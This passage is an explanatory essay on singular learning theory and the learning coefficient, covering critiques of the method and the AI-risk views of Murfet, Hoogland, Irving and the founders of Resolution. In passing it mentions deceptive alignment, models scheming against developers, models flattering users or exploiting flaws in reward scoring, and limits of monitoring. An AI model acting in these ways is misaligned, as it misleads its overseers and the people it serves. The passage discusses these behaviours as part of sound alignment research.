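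They then asked whether the components that matter most when disabled are also the ones whose weights the loss constrains most. For the finished model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 unrelated ones. During training, changes in a component's curvature and changes in its importance had a median correlation of 0.51. Much of that came from a trend across the whole model, since pairing a component's curvature with the typical importance curve of all components gave 0.50. The quantity closest to the LLC tracked changes in importance fairly well outside the circuit (0.47), but hardly at all within it (0.09). They explain that circuit components grow stronger along directions that are already constrained, so a count of constrained directions does not rise.

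This is partial support, because the measurements contain information about which parts matter but would be a poor way to find this circuit or determine when it grew. The agreement also depends on the task. The correlation for the finished model fell from 0.64 to 0.16 when the task was brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified a circuit.

Other papers use the LLC without testing it so directly. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses it as the main tool for tracking how networks learn to sort. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. These papers extend the method to new tasks but do not replicate the original results. Several of those results, including the stages, the head types, the first susceptibilities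 and the first patterning test, come from the same small language model design.

### The objection from gradient descent

The gap between Watanabe's Bayesian theorems and gradient descent matters less for measurement than for prediction. The LLC is a property of the loss around a network, regardless of how the network was trained. But to predict which solution training will find, a researcher must assume that gradient descent favours the same regions as the posterior.

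*Patterning* calls this assumption a hypothesis and offers as evidence its own experiments, in which interventions calculated from the posterior had the predicted effects on ordinary training. The bracket experiment is good evidence because the intervention changed which of the two rules the models learned, even though both rules fit the training data equally well. But it covers one artificial task, and half of it worked in an unexpected way. An earlier study by Zhongtian Chen, Lau, Murfet, Wei and another colleague found that both Bayesian inference and gradient descent make sudden transitions in small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. No theorem yet extends these findings to large networks.

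### The objection from sampling

The estimator may also be inaccurate in large models. Few exact values are known outside linear networks, and recent work such as *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for networks much simpler than a language model. Wang and colleagues, who studied attention heads, acknowledged that they could not guarantee the absolute values of their estimates but had reason to think the order was right. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an alternative measure of volume, partly because LLC sampling is slow and depends on an ad hoc term to keep the samples near the trained weights.

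Ji and colleagues found a more serious problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected only the prior. They therefore limited their samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. In that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the correction for more complicated geometry was typically about 0.03% at one of the settings they checked. This challenges the case for a special theory of singular models, at least for single components of this network.

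Murfet's group has responded to the general worry by testing the method on cases where the right answer is known. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) studied simple automata, machines that read a string and accept or reject it. They proved that if accepted and rejected strings pass through separate intermediate states, certain blocks of the susceptibility table contain at most two independent patterns. Their sampling estimates matched this result. They also constructed an example in which susceptibilities detect structure that curvature cannot. These results show that the method can work, but the automata are tiny, and the results do not settle whether the sampler is reliable in a language model.

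### Does the theory explain generalisation?

In *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A small λ lowers the expected error of Bayesian prediction, but this does not explain why λ should be small for real networks and data.

Two simple models show the difficulty. Both can represent every straight line, one as a + b³x and the other as a³ + bx. If the true function is the constant 1, the first model has λ = 2/3 and the second has λ = 1. If the true function is x, the values are reversed. The theory describes both models correctly, but whether a model learns quickly depends on whether its built-in bias toward certain functions matches the data. An explanation of deep learning would have to show that neural networks have biases that match real-world data.

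Murfet's later work addresses part of this question by connecting λ to a more general idea of simplicity. In the Solomonoff distribution, M, a string of data is probable if short computer programs can produce it. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves that, for data from a suitable source, −log M(data) is at most the free energy in Watanabe's formula, up to a bounded term. If a model with a small λ fits the data well, the data therefore have a short description. This is only an upper bound, so data with a short description may still have a large λ in a given network. The theorem also does not show that real data give neural networks a small λ. In the bracket experiment, most networks trained on the original data learned to count, and the researchers had to measure the trained models to find out how each rule's complexity responded to the data.

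## What do the leaders say about AI risk, and is their case sound?

Watanabe, Murfet, Hoogland and Irving have all discussed the risks of advanced AI, but they differ in their reasons and in how concerned they are. Wei and Gietelink Oldenziel signed a joint position paper in 2025, and van Wingerden co-founded Resolution, which published its position in June 2026. These joint texts do not show how worried each of the three is individually.

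### Watanabe's three difficulties

Watanabe is the most reserved of them. In a short passage on alignment in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), he remarks that AI is developing too fast for anyone to predict its direction. He reports as a common view ("It is said") that human safety and welfare will soon depend on alignment, but gives no date or probability for a disaster. His own contribution is to describe three difficulties that singularities cause.

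The first is that a neural network's weights have no fixed meaning, because many settings of them give the same function. In a classical model of house prices, the parameter for floor area is the amount each extra square metre adds to the price. Inspecting a neural network's weights, by contrast, cannot show whether the network learned what its designer intended.

This also makes it hard to choose a prior. Older Bayesian statistics used the prior to express what people believed before they saw the data, but nobody can hold a belief about a weight that means nothing by itself. Watanabe recommends treating the prior as part of the model and adjusting it to reduce the free energy or the error on new data. That is reasonable for statistics but not enough for alignment, because a prior tuned for accurate prediction carries no information about what the designer wants.

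The remaining difficulty is phase transitions, in which the posterior can jump between regions. A sudden change during training may therefore be ordinary learning or a fault, and it is hard to tell which.

All three difficulties come from the layered structure that lets networks approximate any continuous function, so engineers cannot remove them without giving up much of what makes networks useful. These difficulties explain why alignment is hard to check, but Watanabe does not argue that training tends to produce dangerous systems.

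### Murfet's worries

Murfet had read the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the control of intelligent machines and thought the problem serious, but not pressing, because AI did not work. When Gietelink Oldenziel asked him what singular learning theory could say about alignment, he first answered that it was not useful. He told Filan in May 2024 that the question made him confront two beliefs he had kept apart, that the control problem was real and that AI was now going to work. He was vague about timing, saying it hardly matters to a mathematician whether machines take over the work in 10, 20 or 30 years.

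Murfet's main worry, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, is that a model's abilities may survive a change of circumstances better than its good behaviour does. Patterns such as arithmetic explain many things in the world, so training may fix them deeply in a network. The examples that developers add to make a model behave well may have a shallower effect. In unfamiliar situations the shallower structures might fail first, leaving a capable system without its restraints. Murfet hoped the theory could eventually measure which structures are deep, but called this a motivating story without much support at the time.

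In The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, a 2025 joint interview with Hoogland, Murfet also worried that training may produce a simplified version of what developers ask for. His example was the Windrush scandal, in which Britain deported some people it had earlier allowed to settle without papers. No government had intended this, but officials applied a crude version of the policy. Some safety researchers expect training's tendency toward simplicity to make scheming less likely, because a model that schemes against its developers would need extra machinery. Murfet thought that argument too imprecise to deserve much confidence.

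### Hoogland and the steam engine

Hoogland said in the same interview that nobody understands models well enough to guarantee that one is aligned. Hoogland compared current training to alchemy, with developers throwing the whole internet into a cauldron and hoping for the best, and wants training to become more like industrial chemistry.

In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland pointed to harms that had already appeared, including suicides and models that flatter users or exploit flaws in how developers score them. Hoogland fears that worse will follow, and compares AI with the steam engine, which engineers improved by trial and error. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics, which explained how the engines worked, followed two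 to five decades later. Hoogland sees guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities as today's valves and pressure tests, and thinks such tests will not be enough in the long run.

The history is less encouraging than Hoogland suggests. The committee could recommend useful precautions long before the theory existed. Boiler explosions were also local, so engineers could learn from each one, while a serious failure by a superintelligent system might leave no chance to try again. That makes it more valuable to understand such systems in advance, but it gives no reason to expect that the understanding will come in time. Thermodynamics also helped engineers build more powerful engines, and a theory of deep learning might help developers build more powerful AI.

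### The position paper, step by step

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, turn these concerns into an argument. Wei, Gietelink Oldenziel and Murfet are among the authors. It runs as follows:

1. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations.
2. The main alignment methods work by changing the training data, which affects a network's internal structure only indirectly.
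3. Training can favour a simple solution over the one the data specify.
4. Aligning powerful AI therefore requires understanding how data shape internal structure, and how that structure shapes behaviour.

The bracket experiment supports step 1, although an ordinary test on strings left out of training revealed which rule each network had learned. So tests that resemble the training data are not enough, but well-chosen tests can catch some of the differences. No choice of test questions reliably exposes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing only because it is pretending.

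Step 2 is accurate for the methods the paper lists, such as training on example answers, human preferences or written principles. Other safeguards, such as monitoring a model in use, do not change the training data. Data alone also do not determine what a model learns, since the bracket networks did not all learn the same rule. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, adds a further complication because, as the authors acknowledge, the model then helps to determine its own training data.

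Step 3 applies Watanabe's phase transitions to alignment. If the intended behaviour is the complex, accurate solution and a cruder rule is the simple one, the posterior favours the crude rule as long as

n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

In the earlier example, regions A and B differed in loss by 0.01, and the change came at about 7,100 examples. When two rules disagree only in rare cases, their average losses differ less and the change comes later. With the same difference in λ, it comes at about 91,000 examples for a loss difference of 0.001 and about 1.1 million for 0.0001. A Bayesian learner would therefore pick up rare exceptions last, even if they matter a great deal to people. This can happen even when the data specify the right behaviour perfectly.

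Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not necessarily find the solutions the posterior favours. As evidence that training sometimes behaves like the posterior, they cite an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learned to solve regression problems from a limited set of tasks. Memorising the tasks gave the lowest loss, but the models first approached a simpler, general method, and Murfet says that many never left it. Training can therefore miss the solution with the lowest loss, though in this case a developer would usually prefer the simpler one. The experiment does not address whether the simple alternatives to good behaviour are harmful.

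The conclusion in step 4 is stronger than the other steps justify. They show only that without this understanding, nobody can be confident in advance that a powerful system will behave well. A company might still build an aligned system without knowing why it worked, just as early engineers built many boilers that never exploded. The authors reply that theory becomes essential when people push a technology far beyond familiar conditions, as with nuclear reactors. They concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but counter that researchers have already found interpretable features in large language models and that astronomers worked out what happens inside stars.

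### What Resolution's founders and Irving say

The founders of Resolution make a narrower claim, which the argument supports better. They wrote in June 2026 that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. They think the companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to provide confidence, before anyone trains such a system, that things will go well. A heading in their announcement reads "Alignment is not on track", but in the text they say it is unclear whether alignment is on track.

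The founders want principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well under controlled conditions will also behave well in the world. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and the founders do not aim to prove them for neural networks. They plan to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can.

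The founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they are pursuing several. If five approaches, for example, each had a 10% chance of success and failed independently, the chance that at least one would work is 41%. Approaches that rely on the same automated research and face the same deadline would tend to fail together, which lowers that chance. The founders hope that partial successes will fill each other's gaps, which would raise it.

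In an interview recorded on 29 June 2026 and published by Reed (2026), Irving called for governments to slow AI development now. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but says it could take 10 to 20. Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to bring about a slowdown. Resolution's launch announcement does not call for one.

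Irving thinks the companies' plans could work. They combine training a model's character, using AI to help supervise AI, and close monitoring. But nobody has a strong argument that they will work, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. Irving expects a marked change once models surpass the people supervising them, and doubts that good behaviour will carry over. At DeepMind, Irving worked on a chatbot that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems.

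### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

Filan suggested to Murfet that a better theory of deep learning might help cause a catastrophe as much as prevent one. Murfet replied that this depends on what limits progress. If companies can reach dangerous capabilities without deep new insights, the theory adds little to the danger. If progress stalls, theory might restart it, and he would then have to reconsider. He said Gietelink Oldenziel held a somewhat different position, apparently one that takes the possibility of a stall more seriously. Murfet admitted that he had no systematic way to weigh the risk and that his answer might look foolish within six months.

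Events have so far supported Murfet's reply, since no stall has forced him to reconsider. But the research has changed. The structure that patterning produces can be a skill as easily as a value, and the earlier formation of induction heads was a small gain in capability. Hoogland made the general point in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that alignment techniques are capability techniques applied to different data. Resolution's launch announcement sets no threshold for holding back a dangerous result.

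### Knobs without settings

The founders of Resolution concede that singular learning theory might supply the "knobs" for training but not the settings, meaning the behaviour to aim for. In the bracket experiment, the researchers could state both rules exactly and choose between them, but nobody can state honesty or good judgement that exactly. The position paper also sets aside the question of whose purposes an AI system should serve.

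The founders expect scalable oversight to help with the settings. One proposed method trains AI systems to debate each other in front of a judge. Even if the best debate strategy is safe, the method is useless if training never reaches it. Learning theory might show whether training can. Because scalable oversight and learning theory depend on each other, a failure in one would weaken the other.

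### Time and automation

Irving's main estimate is that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 or 2029. That leaves two or three years, which is very little time to turn results like the trial on a biased reward model into a method that companies rely on. The work has better prospects if superintelligence takes 10 to 20 years, or if governments slow its development. Irving told Reed that even a negative result could help, because proof that an alignment method faces a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down or ruling out an unsafe way of training.

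The founders argue for automating the research by pointing to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and to AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. They are still not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming. Research depends on judgement, and some errors of judgement are very hard to catch. Resolution therefore plans to screen results with theory and experiments, and to have models from different families check each other's work.

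These checks catch some errors better than others. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the definitions capture what matters for safety. The founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Experiments can reveal a bad definition if someone looks beyond the main result. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet measured each rule separately, which is the only reason they found that one of their predictions had failed. An automated system that checked only the final accuracy would have counted the experiment as a success and kept the wrong explanation.
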